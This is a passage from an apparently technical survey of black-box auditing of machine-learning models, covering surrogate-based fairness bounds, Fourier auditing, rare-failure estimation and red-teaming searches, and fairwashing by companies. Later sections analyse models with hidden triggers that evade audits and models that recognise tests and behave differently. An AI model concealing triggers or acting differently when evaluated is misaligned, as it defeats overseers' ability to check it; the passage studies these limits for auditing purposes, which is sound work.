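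The third row separates the two sources of the saving by using BAFA's interval but choosing queries by stratified sampling. On the comments, adding the interval reduced the number of queries from 5,956 to 457, a factor of 13, and choosing queries by disagreement reduced it by a further factor of 3. On the biographies, the factors were 3.4 and 1.5. Most of the saving therefore came from using BERT to fill in the unqueried answers rather than from active selection.

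The factor of 41 is also partly due to bad luck in the results for the baseline, stratified sampling. On the comments, its average error was 0.064 after 250 queries and 0.039 after 1,000. If the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of queries, as is usual, stratified sampling should need about 2,600 to 3,800 queries to reach 0.02. BAFA would then need 18 to 26 times fewer queries, which is still a large advantage.

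A second baseline favoured inputs to which the audited model gave middling scores, and it did worse than stratified sampling. Hartmann and colleagues don't describe a correction for this uneven sampling or compare BAFA with the unbiased reweighting used in active testing.

### A small gap makes a loose target easy

On the biographies, an auditor who sent no queries and reported a gap of zero would be wrong by at most 0.045. This already meets the tolerance of 0.05, so the corresponding column of the table can't show that any method works. The average errors at fixed budgets are more informative:

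| Biographies | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA | 0.098 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Bayesian optimisation without the interval | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Stratified sampling | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.025 |
| Reporting zero | 0.02–0.045 | 0.02–0.045 | 0.02–0.045 |

After 100 queries, BAFA's average error was more than twice the gap it was meant to measure. Hartmann and colleagues think the mismatch between BERT and GPT-4.1-mini probably caused this. With so few answers, the two surrogates can also differ greatly, and the midpoint between two extreme models may not be close to the true value.

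BAFA's error then fell quickly but soon levelled off. Quadrupling the budget from 250 to 1,000 queries lowered the error only from 0.022 to 0.018, whereas sampling error alone would have halved. This suggests that the surrogates introduced a bias. At 1,000 queries, the method without surrogate bounds was more accurate.

There was no such plateau on the comments, where BAFA's average error fell from 0.046 after 100 queries to 0.020 after 250 and 0.010 after 1,000. Since the true gap was 0.14, an auditor could have identified a serious disparity early.

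### When to stop

Experiments can compare methods by the number of queries each needs before its average error falls below ε. An auditor can't use this criterion to decide when to stop, because computing the error requires knowing the true gap. A sequential test, such as that of Pitsiorlas and colleagues, uses only the observed answers to decide when to stop. Step 3 of BAFA includes such a rule, but Hartmann and colleagues switched it off and ran their audits for 75 rounds.

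Their tests varied the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, used to find each pair of surrogates. The results suggest how the rule would have behaved. The table gives averages at the end of the audits.

| Version | Epochs | Width of interval | Error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 8 | 0.169 | 0.024 |
| Disagreement | 10 | 0.183 | 0.025 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 8 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
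| Bayesian optimisation | 10 | 0.139 | 0.014 |

With disagreement-based selection, half the final width was about 0.09, so a typical audit with ε = 0.02 would have used its whole budget without stopping, although its estimate was fairly accurate. With Bayesian optimisation and eight epochs, the rule would have stopped most audits, but the narrow interval was misleading. On average, half the width was 0.0045 and the error of the midpoint was 0.022, so the true gap was at least 0.017 outside the interval.

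The tolerance for matching scores widens the bounds somewhat, and more queries can't remove this extra width. If the audited model gives a hateful comment 0.505 and a harmless one 0.495, a surrogate may score them 0.496 and 0.504, matching both to within 0.01 but reversing their order. ROC-AUC depends only on that order. GPT-4.1-mini returned whole percentages, so on the biographies the tolerance was one step of the scale.

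An auditor has to choose the number of epochs and other training settings, and these choices affect the error. With disagreement-based selection and only three epochs, 44% of audits never got the error down to 0.02. A poor choice of batch size (the number of examples in each training step) raised the final error from 0.016 to 0.087. Hartmann and colleagues could compare such settings because they knew the true gap. An outside auditor doesn't know it, so they would have to tune BAFA on another model and hope that the same settings worked on the one being audited.

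### How often the interval contains the truth

On the comments, the interval contained the true gap 95.4% of the time with disagreement-based selection and 99.9% with Bayesian optimisation. On the biographies, the figures were 33.3% and 37.0%.

These percentages are calculated over rounds pooled across audits, so an early round with a very wide, almost uninformative interval counts as a success. An auditor needs to know how often the interval contains the true value when it first becomes narrow enough to stop, and that rate could be below 95% even on the comments.

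Hartmann and colleagues point out that on the biographies the interval missed the true gap by less than 0.01 on average, including the rounds in which it contained the gap. When it missed, the true gap was about 0.015 outside the interval, a distance equal to a third or more of the gap. They conclude that when the surrogate and the audited model have different architectures, the interval is an "operational proxy" and doesn't guarantee coverage.

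A proxy could still be useful if wide intervals went with large errors. The correlation between width and error was 0.74 to 0.85 on the comments and about 0.4 on the biographies. But width and error both tend to shrink as queries accumulate, so they would be correlated across rounds even if width carried no information beyond the number of queries sent. These correlations therefore don't show whether width predicts error among audits with the same number of queries, which an auditor would need to know.

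### What the surrogates assume

The impossibility results for rich model classes show that a few answers can't restrict a model that may behave arbitrarily everywhere else, and this applies to ROC-AUC too. After 144 queries to a pool of 50,000 comments, a model that could give any scores to the rest might rank one group's comments almost perfectly and the other's almost perfectly backwards, so the gap between the groups' ROC-AUCs could be anywhere from close to −1 to close to 1. BAFA avoids this problem by replacing the class of all models with a much smaller set of surrogates.

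The training keeps this set small and the interval narrow, not the number of weights in BERT. A network with 110 million weights can fit a few hundred arbitrary scores, so an exact search over all settings of the weights would probably also give a uselessly wide interval. But each surrogate starts from a BERT that has already learned from ordinary text, and a few epochs of training can change it only to a limited extent. It therefore gives similar scores to texts that are similar according to what BERT has learned. The auditor is in effect assuming that the audited model does the same.

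The interval is valid only if training finds surrogates that match the answers, at least one with a gap as large as the true one or larger, and at least one with a gap as small or smaller. Training a neural network is not guaranteed to find the largest and smallest gaps, and if it stops short of them, the interval is too narrow. The exact range of gaps would depend on the surrogate class and the answers, but not on the length of training. In the table of training lengths, however, two more epochs with Bayesian optimisation widened the average interval from 0.009 to 0.139.

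In the first study, the assumption was close to true because HateBERT has the same architecture as the BERT surrogates. Hartmann and colleagues also tried DistilBERT (66 million weights) and RoBERTa (about 125 million). After 500 queries, all three surrogates had errors between 0.013 and 0.017, although with only three seeds each. The size of the surrogate therefore seems to matter little, but all three belong to the same family as the audited model. Hartmann and colleagues suggest trying GPT-2 as a surrogate for GPT-4.1-mini and leave this to future work.

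An auditor could reserve some random queries to test the assumption. Comparing scores on them isn't enough, because the single surrogate ranked comments well long before it reproduced the gap. Comparing the gaps themselves requires the large random sample that BAFA is supposed to replace. For an error rate or an approval rate, it is safer to use the surrogates' predictions in a reweighted estimate, where their mistakes cancel on average.

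The interval is also not guaranteed to hold if the model later changes. It covers a replacement model only if that model reproduces the recorded answers and its gap is within the range found using the surrogates.

### Computing time

Hartmann and colleagues used 828 hours of GPU time for 196 runs, or about four hours per run. Training the two extreme surrogates, which BAFA repeats in every round, took between 60% and 70% of that time. They suggest training the surrogates less often, starting each from its previous version, and training the two in parallel.

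Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of a query. On the biographies, BAFA with disagreement-based selection took about 17 seconds of computing per query. An auditor who somehow knew to stop after 340 queries would need 1.6 hours of computing and save about 1,400 queries compared with stratified sampling. That is about four seconds of GPU time per saved query, or a tenth of a cent at one dollar per GPU-hour. An auditor who continued for the full 1,204 queries would need 5.7 hours and save only 544 queries, at about 38 seconds, or one cent, each. BAFA is therefore more attractive when the provider limits the number of queries than when it only charges a small fee for them.

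### Properties as sums of Fourier coefficients

An earlier paper, *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2025), describes the audited model with a formula instead of training neural networks to imitate it. Its method breaks the model into simple parts and computes the audited property from their sizes.

The method is easiest to follow for yes-or-no features, coded +1 and −1, when all combinations are equally common. Approval also counts as +1 and refusal as −1. For every set S of features, let χ_S(x) be the product of applicant x's values for those features. Any model h can then be written as

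h(x) = sum over all S of ĥ(S) · χ_S(x), where ĥ(S) is the average of h(x) · χ_S(x).

The numbers ĥ(S) are the model's Fourier coefficients. Suppose a lender approves applicants who meet at least two of three conditions: owning a home (x₁), having a permanent job (x₂) and belonging to group 1 (x₃). Then

h(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The demographic parity gap is the coefficient of x₃, the group variable. Here it is ½, which matches the lender's approval rates of three quarters for group 1 and one quarter for group 0.

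Robustness uses all the coefficients. Suppose someone flips each feature independently with probability (1 − ρ)/2. The probability that the decision changes is

½ · (1 − sum over all S of ρ^|S| · ĥ(S)²),

where |S| is the number of features in S. If each feature flips with probability 10%, then ρ = 0.8 and the lender's decision changes 13.6% of the time. (Ajarra and colleagues print the sum alone as the probability of a change. For a lender that approves everybody, that gives 1, although its decision never changes.) They use a similar formula for individual fairness, which asks whether people with similar features get the same decision, but let only some of the features change.

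When features are correlated, the products overlap, so Ajarra and colleagues replace them with functions that do not overlap under the actual distribution of applicants. For instance, if a third feature always equals the product of the first two, every part that contains the third feature drops out.

### Finding the large coefficients

With 20 features there are 2²⁰, or about a million, coefficients. For a model that answers +1 or −1, their squares add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can be 0.1 or larger in size. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, originally from cryptography, finds these without estimating all the others:

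1. Split the coefficients into those whose sets contain the first feature and those whose sets don't.
2. Estimate the sum of squares in each part, and discard any part in which the sum is too small to include a large coefficient.
3. Split the remaining parts by the second feature, and continue until each part contains a single coefficient.

To estimate a part's sum of squares, the auditor queries pairs of applicants who share the same values for the features not yet used in a split but have independent random values for the rest. The auditor multiplies the model's answer for each applicant by that applicant's values for the split features in the part's sets, multiplies the two results together and averages over many pairs. Because the auditor constructs these applicants, some may not resemble any real person when features are correlated. The textbook version needs on the order of 1/τ⁴ pairs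 per feature to find coefficients of size τ, or 10,000 for τ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ajarra and colleagues use a faster, "dynamic" version.

For the demographic parity gap, the auditor doesn't need this search, because they know in advance which coefficient matters. They can estimate it by averaging h(x) · x₃ over random applicants. With groups of equal size, this takes about as many queries as an ordinary random audit. The upper bound that Ajarra and colleagues give for group fairness is also of order (1/ε²) · ln(1/δ), up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound, of order δ/ε², is weak when the auditor wants high confidence, because it shrinks with δ.

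The stated rate for robustness and individual fairness is better, of order (1/ε) · √ln(1/δ). This can't hold for every model. If a lender with 20 yes-or-no features decided each possible application by tossing a biased coin, an auditor would need about 4,900 answers to tell an approval rate of 75% from one of 77% with 95% confidence. When robustness is measured by flipping each feature with probability 10%, these two lenders differ by 1.8 percentage points. An auditor who could estimate robustness to within 0.9 points could therefore tell them apart, but at that precision 1/ε is only about 110. The faster rate needs extra structure in the model, such as a few large coefficients that account for nearly all its behaviour.

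Random sampling can also estimate robustness without Fourier coefficients. The auditor submits random applicants together with altered copies and counts how often the decision changes, which takes 738 pairs for a 5-point tolerance. However, sampling needs new altered copies for each probability of flipping, whereas a single set of coefficients gives the robustness for every probability, as well as the fairness measures.

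Ajarra and colleagues also prove that their audit of group fairness is "manipulation-proof" when the company changes up to half of the coefficients. This guarantee is weaker than Yan and Zhang's. Ajarra and colleagues don't restrict the model class, and without such a restriction Yan and Zhang's guarantee would require querying nearly everybody.

In experiments on several types of model, the method estimated robustness and individual fairness more accurately than the baselines. For group fairness, it was more accurate and took less computing time than earlier auditing methods.

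The coefficients also give the auditor a check on the result, which BAFA does not provide. If the squares of the coefficients found so far add up to 0.95, out of a total of 1, the missing ones can change the estimated robustness by at most 2.5 percentage points, apart from sampling error. If a lender decided each of the million possible applications by tossing a fair coin, a typical coefficient would be about 0.001. The search would find no large coefficients, and the auditor would see that nearly all of the total was missing.

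The method works on features with a limited number of possible values. The auditor therefore has to sort incomes into bands, and can't detect differences in treatment within a band. Comments or biographies would need as many coefficients as there are possible texts, so the auditor would first have to reduce each text to a short list of features, such as whether it contains a slur. The coefficients would then describe the model only to the extent that those features determine its answers.

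## Looking for rare or hidden failures

A few hundred answers are enough to reveal a large approval gap, but an audit of that size may miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries. An auditor who sees no failures has to work out which failure rates that result rules out.

### What a clean record proves

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, n random queries all miss the failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This limit falls to 0.05 when pn = ln 20, or about 3. After n queries without a failure, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most

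3/n.

If n random queries turn up no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 queries with no failures. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150 million for a margin that narrow, because it also has to cover failure rates near one half, where answers vary most. As with other direct estimates, the number of queries needed doesn't depend on the model class.

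Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100,000 failures a day for a service that handles a billion daily queries. If a model fails on one input in a million, an audit of 100,000 random queries has about a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) of finding no failures.

A good model can also fail the audit by chance. A model that fails once in 100,000 queries on average, a tenth of the rate the bound allows, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. With exactly one failure, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would have needed about 47,000 queries to establish the same bound. Adding queries until the bound is low enough would invalidate the guarantee, as stopping early does in an ordinary test.

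Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more queries than detecting a single failure. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, about 300,000 random queries give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes 10 million queries.

### Searching for failures

An auditor who only wants examples of failures can search for them, which is known as red teaming. The queries needn't represent any population, so the auditor can follow up whatever looks promising.

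An early method that used few queries came from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. They start with a large pool of possible messages to a chatbot and a classifier that scores how offensive each reply is:

1. The auditor sends some random messages from the pool.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried message from the scores of similar ones, is fitted to the results. It also gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
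3. The auditor sends the messages with the greatest expected improvement over the scores so far, after a deduction for resembling failures already found.
4. The auditor refits the model and repeats.

In a second version, the auditor also replaces words in the chosen messages. The table shows the share of 20,000 queries that drew an offensive reply from BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot of that period.

| Pool of messages | Random choice | Selection | Selection and editing |
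|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 0.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary dialogues (ConvAI2) | 1.1% | 4.3% | 44.0% |
| Dialogues written to provoke | 25.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% |

Only the random column estimates how common failures are, and each estimate applies only to the pool sampled. The first pool holds a million messages, so about 8,000 would have drawn an offensive reply. Selection found about 2,060 of these, or a quarter, by querying 2% of the pool. Selection is excellent for finding failures, but its hit rate of 10.3% is thirteen times the failure rate.

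A search that finds nothing doesn't bound the failure rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that an optimiser may search the wrong kind of input or get stuck, and may also find failures too rare ever to occur in use. A search for high classifier scores also turns up harmless replies that the classifier misjudges.

### Estimating rare failures from answers alone

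An auditor can estimate a failure rate from a search by correcting for the uneven sampling, as in active testing. Kim and colleagues did this for school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that failures cluster. On a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, for example, 82% of the failures of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b came from versions with the fraction 2/7.

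The auditor first draws all values with equal probability. Over ten rounds, it raises the probability of values that are common among failures, while still drawing a fixed share uniformly. In the best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this took 156 times fewer queries than uniform sampling to reach an equally narrow interval. On another problem, the same model's failures were more spread out, and the method saved almost no queries. These comparisons use the best settings found after the fact, which an auditor wouldn't know in advance.

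The method also needs failures to learn from, so a round without any leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the model fails on only one input in a million, the auditor would be sampling at random for most of the audit.

A graded measure of severity can guide the search before the first failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for answers that run on far too long, with length in tokens as the measure. Their method, RareTrap, works in levels:

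1. The auditor sends 1,000 random prompts and notes the length that the longest 10% of answers reach.
2. Starting from those 100 prompts, the auditor makes small random changes and rejects any that bring the answer below that length, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
3. The auditor sets a new length in the same way and repeats, until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target.
4. The estimate is 0.1 for every completed level, multiplied together and then by the share of answers that reach the target at the last level.

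For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the intermediate lengths were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and the target was 6,000. The estimated failure rate was 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 2.3 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries. Random sampling with the same number of queries would have found less than one failure on average.

This failure rate applies to prompts built from random numbers using a second language model's vocabulary, not to prompts from real users. It also depends heavily on the second model. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated chance of a 20,000-token answer was 0.9% with prompts from Qwen3-0.6B and 54.5% with prompts from Nemotron itself. The average estimates agreed with direct sampling in four comparisons, but these covered only rates high enough to measure by direct sampling.

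### Estimates that use the model's probabilities

Several methods can find rarer failures, but they need access that an outside auditor often lacks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. The method alters the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common, then collects answers from this steered copy. It weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. About 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling.

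The reference values for this comparison came from 10,000 direct answers per request. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of that size contains about ten harmful answers, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000 it contains about one, so the comparison is a weak test of the accuracy of the smallest estimates.

Angell and colleagues also show that a single answer can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. Some of this increase may come from errors by the automatic judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. Wording also mattered. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst of 25 paraphrases raised Phi-4's estimated probability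 of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

The steered copy has to produce every kind of harmful answer that the original produces. Otherwise, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), answers that the copy rarely gives receive enormous weights, and the estimate becomes erratic or collapses.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the way safety training changed the model's token probabilities to make failures more frequent, then measure the higher rates and extrapolate back to the actual rate. With about 1,000 judged answers and a low-compute scan of unjudged ones, they estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000 for versions of Qwen3-8B, where direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble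 Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but keep shifting their sampling effort to unfinished answers whose internal representations suggest a coming failure.

Estimates for still rarer events can be checked only on very small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used models with one to four layers, on which earlier researchers had run 4.3 billion random inputs. It tested methods for estimating how often a model would output a particular token, where the true probability was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Methods that searched over inputs often found no cases and gave an estimate of zero. A method that recombined internal activations avoided zeros but overestimated the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from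 token to token. An auditor whose main fear is missing a danger might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour and convert it into the score −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it beyond them.

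The exponent of the probability shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. If one test query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for one query in 10,000, and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these experiments used the model's token probabilities for one particular harmful answer. An auditor who can't see those probabilities has to sample each query repeatedly, and sampling 1,000 queries 100 times each takes 100,000 answers.

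The forecast also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the riskiest test queries provide information about the queries that will fail. A model that behaves perfectly until a particular trigger appears violates the second assumption and may violate the first.

### Failures behind a hidden trigger

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies such models. A trigger is present in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of deployment inputs. (Here ε is a frequency, not the auditor's tolerance.) Without the trigger, the model answers exactly as a safe model would. With it, the model's average harm per answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs from the safe model's by L. In one example, a self-driving car's test data contain almost no snow, but its owner lives in a snowy region.

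Suppose the auditor has to estimate the average harm in deployment and knows that the model is either safe or of this kind. The two possible values differ by at least δL. Unless one of the m test queries contains the trigger, the answers are the same for both models, and any estimate is then wrong by at least δL/2 on average over the two. The average error is therefore at least

(δL/2) · (1 − ε)^m.

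Srivastava proves the bound with a factor of δL/4, half of what the argument here gives, and derives an error of at least (5/24)δL when mε is at most 1/6. The table uses the stronger bound from the argument here, with ε = 1 in 10,000, δ = 10% and L = 1.

| Random test queries | Chance of never meeting the trigger | Average error, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 90% | 4.5 points |
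| 10,000 | 37% | 1.8 points |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.2 points |

The change happens when mε, the expected number of test queries containing the trigger, is about 1. By 30,000 queries, the rule of three applies, and the auditor has probably seen the trigger take effect.

Most of the error in the table comes from the difference between test and deployment. If the auditor could sample deployment inputs, 10% of the queries would contain the trigger, and the bound after 1,000 queries would fall from 4.5 points to almost zero. An auditor who finds the trigger but doesn't know how often users will encounter it still can't calculate the harm.

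### Can adaptive queries find the trigger?

For adaptive auditors, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all inputs, so every new query hits it with the same probability ε, whatever the earlier answers were. The resulting bound on the error is (εL/4)(1 − mε). For 1,000 queries in the example, this is about 0.002 percentage points, which is too small to concern an auditor. The bound contains ε instead of δ because a randomly scattered trigger is, on average, no more common in deployment than in testing.

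A large risk can stay hidden from an adaptive auditor only if the deployment inputs contain something the auditor can't guess. Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, a message and a code, and the model misbehaves if the function turns the code into the message. Whoever holds the key can add a matching code to every message, so δ = 1. An auditor who picks both parts at random almost never gets a match. The auditor must also be unable to compute the function, since otherwise they could pick any code and compute the matching message.

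A one-way function doesn't guarantee this on its own. RSA, the best-known function of this kind, maps 1 to 1 for every key, so an auditor could set off the trigger by sending 1 as both message and code. A random password that accompanies every deployment input gives the same separation without cryptography. If the password is 128 random bits, a billion queries have only about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of guessing it. The argument therefore depends on a secret shared by the model and its users, and on the model's outputs revealing nothing about it.

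If the model's outputs did contain hints, an adaptive search could be very fast. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords of 20 letters, but if the model also returned a risk score that rose slightly with every correct letter, the auditor could find the password one position at a time. Each position would require trying at most 25 further letters, so the whole search would take at most about 500 queries. RareTrap uses the same kind of gradual signal when it moves from long answers to longer ones.

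Similarity between triggers also helps, but usually only after the auditor has found the first failure. Once the car has failed in one snowy scene, the auditor can try others. An auditor who can guess the kind of trigger can test for it from the start. If snow appears in one test image in 10,000, random sampling takes about 30,000 queries to include it with 95% probability. An auditor who lists 1,000 driving conditions and tests each once finds the failure within 1,000 queries, provided that snow is on the list and the car always fails in it.

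Srivastava also tries to cover models whose behaviour on trigger inputs only partly reveals them. However, the expression derived for adaptive auditors is zero when the behaviour reveals them completely, which contradicts the main theorem for that case. It therefore remains open how much the behaviour must reveal for an adaptive search to succeed.

These limits, too, result from rich model classes, in this case classes that include models with arbitrary triggers. Srivastava does not claim that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

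### What access to internals adds

Srivastava contrasts these limits with an auditor who has a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal state and reports whether the hidden trigger is active. If the probe is right in a share α₁ of cases with the trigger and α₀ of cases without it, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the harm to within t, except with probability η, the theorem asks for

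18 / (γ²t²) · ln(12/η)

inputs from deployment and as many from testing. For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases and t = η = 0.05, this is about 61,700 of each.

The comparison is unequal because the auditor with access to internals also receives deployment inputs, and the black-box auditor doesn't. With random deployment inputs and a way to score the answers, a black-box audit needs only 738 queries for the same guarantee. The deployment inputs therefore remove the obstacle in this theorem, rather than the internals. Internals would matter more if they revealed a trigger the auditor had never seen, but the theorem assumes a working probe and gives no method for building one.

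### Models that recognise a test

The trigger could also be the absence of signs that a test is under way. Queries that the model recognises as tests would then never trigger the failure, and however many of them it passes, the results bound only its failure rate on recognisable tests. Srivastava cites earlier research as evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. A model that recognises tests doesn't necessarily behave worse elsewhere, but its audit results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

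Realistic queries reduce this problem. Eshra and colleagues cite OpenAI's deployment simulation, which measures unwanted behaviour in conversations that resemble real use. This method also becomes less precise when the behaviour is rare.

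## What to ask for when queries are not enough

The audits described so far assume that the company answers the auditor with the same model it uses on its customers. A company that recognises an audit can answer with a fairer model instead, a practice researchers call fairwashing. Random sampling then gives a precise estimate for the wrong model. If the model class is rich, the company can also switch after the audit to a different model that still gives every answer the auditor recorded. More queries solve neither problem, so the auditor needs some other kind of information or a commitment from the company.

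### Private labelled data

An auditor who knows the right answers can notice when a company gives up accuracy to look fair. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, describe the audit as a game:

1. The auditor holds applications with known outcomes, such as whether each borrower repaid, and submits them all at once.
2. If the real model's answers show a gap, the company changes as few of them as it can to close it.
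3. The auditor computes the gap and counts the answers that contradict the known outcomes. If the error rate is above a threshold, the auditor accuses the company of manipulation.

The data must be private. At least one set of answers must be both fair and accurate enough to pass, or the auditor could fail every company without sending a query. A company that knows the outcomes and the threshold can submit such a set, so a public data set gives no protection.

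A company that doesn't know the outcomes can still hide a gap if its real model is more accurate than the threshold requires. Suppose the auditor has 500 applicants from each group and accepts error rates of up to 20%. The real model is wrong about 15% of applicants and has a gap of 10 points. To close the gap, the company changes 50 answers in one group, or 5% of the total. Even if every change makes a right answer wrong, the error rate only rises to 20%. If one group made up 30% of the sample, changing 5% of all answers within that group would hide a gap of about 17 points. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of answers the company can change grows in proportion.

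Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also give a formula for the probability of detection. It treats a set of n answers as a point in n-dimensional space and assumes that the real model's answers are equally likely to be anywhere within a distance τ of the known outcomes. The distance from those outcomes to the nearest answers without a gap is δ. The printed formula contains a sign error: for three queries and δ/τ = ½, it gives a probability of 1.25. The correct version, which gives 1/8, is

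1 − (1/Wₙ) · [ ∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2) ],

where the integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ/τ), and Wₙ is the same integral from 0 to π/2. If the true outcomes have no gap, δ = 0 and the auditor never detects anything. If they have a gap of 10 points, the groups are equal in size and the threshold is 20%, about 620 queries give a 95% chance of detection.

That figure is optimistic. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all the points within τ of the outcomes are almost exactly τ away. The assumption therefore puts the real model's error rate right at the threshold, leaving no slack to exploit.

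In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points by applying standard methods for repairing unfair models only to its audit answers. The models predicted who had a job from US census records for Minnesota (ACSEmployment) and attributes such as smiling from photographs of celebrities (CelebA). The researchers then set the threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train and raised the budget from 100 to 5,000 queries. The gap a company could hide fell to zero only for smiling, an easy task on which all models have similar accuracy. With a threshold this tight, an honest company with a slightly worse model would fail the test.

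Private outcomes are hard to collect. A lender, for example, has no repayment records for applicants it refused. Also, once the auditor has submitted a batch of applications, the company has seen them and can prepare in case the auditor uses them again.

### A second source of answers

An auditor can compare the answers from the official audit interface with those ordinary users receive. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the 2024 European elections, when researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data-access interface and its public one.

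If the auditor can match audit answers exactly to real decisions, it takes very few checks to catch a lender that changes its answers, whatever the model's capacity. Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 12% of women, and the rules require the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's. To pass, the lender has to approve 40% of women in the audit, so it changes the answers for 28% of all women. If the auditor knows the real decisions for ten randomly chosen women, there is a 96% chance that at least one contradicts the audit answer.

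The match is usually imperfect. In the paper's main experiment, the audit interface recorded gender but the user interface showed only names. The auditor guessed gender from the last letters of the first name and was right 94.2% of the time. An honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 checks, so the auditor flagged the company only at about a dozen. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for these checks, it caught a company that had changed 32% of women's refusals 70% of the time. About 340 checks raised this detection rate to 100%, but left fewer queries for measuring fairness.

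The paper's detection formula gives a probability of nearly 100% for 127 checks, perhaps because it treats 32% of all checked answers as changed. A second formula, for the smallest manipulation that lets an unfair company pass, always gives a negative number. An auditor planning a budget should instead calculate directly how many answers the company would have to change to pass, as in the example of the 50% and 12% approval rates.

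The auditor must estimate the error rate of the matching from independent data, such as a census. If the company supplies this figure, it can exaggerate it enough to pass off its manipulation as matching errors. The method also assumes that the company can't recognise the auditor on the user interface. The auditor can avoid this problem by collecting decisions from real customers, though this takes time and raises privacy questions. Continuing to collect them after the audit can also reveal a later change of model.

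### Explanations

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many fewer queries an auditor needs if the company explains each answer. The audit tests for feature sensitivity, meaning that changing one feature, such as the postcode, can change the decision. Without explanations, the auditor submits random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, 299 pairs are enough to find one with 95% probability.

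A counterfactual explanation is the closest application that would get the opposite decision. For a linear rule, the shortest path to the decision boundary is perpendicular to it, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. Suppose the counterfactual for a refused applicant has an income 0.6 units higher, debts 0.8 units lower and the same postcode. The weights of income and debts are then in the ratio 0.6 to −0.8, and the postcode has a weight of zero.

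This settles the question with one query. The counterfactual is on the boundary, so it also reveals the cut-off, and the auditor can then compute the demographic parity gap from unlabelled applications. By comparison, binary search took up to 1,242 queries to find the boundary of a rule on 20 features with a one-point tolerance.

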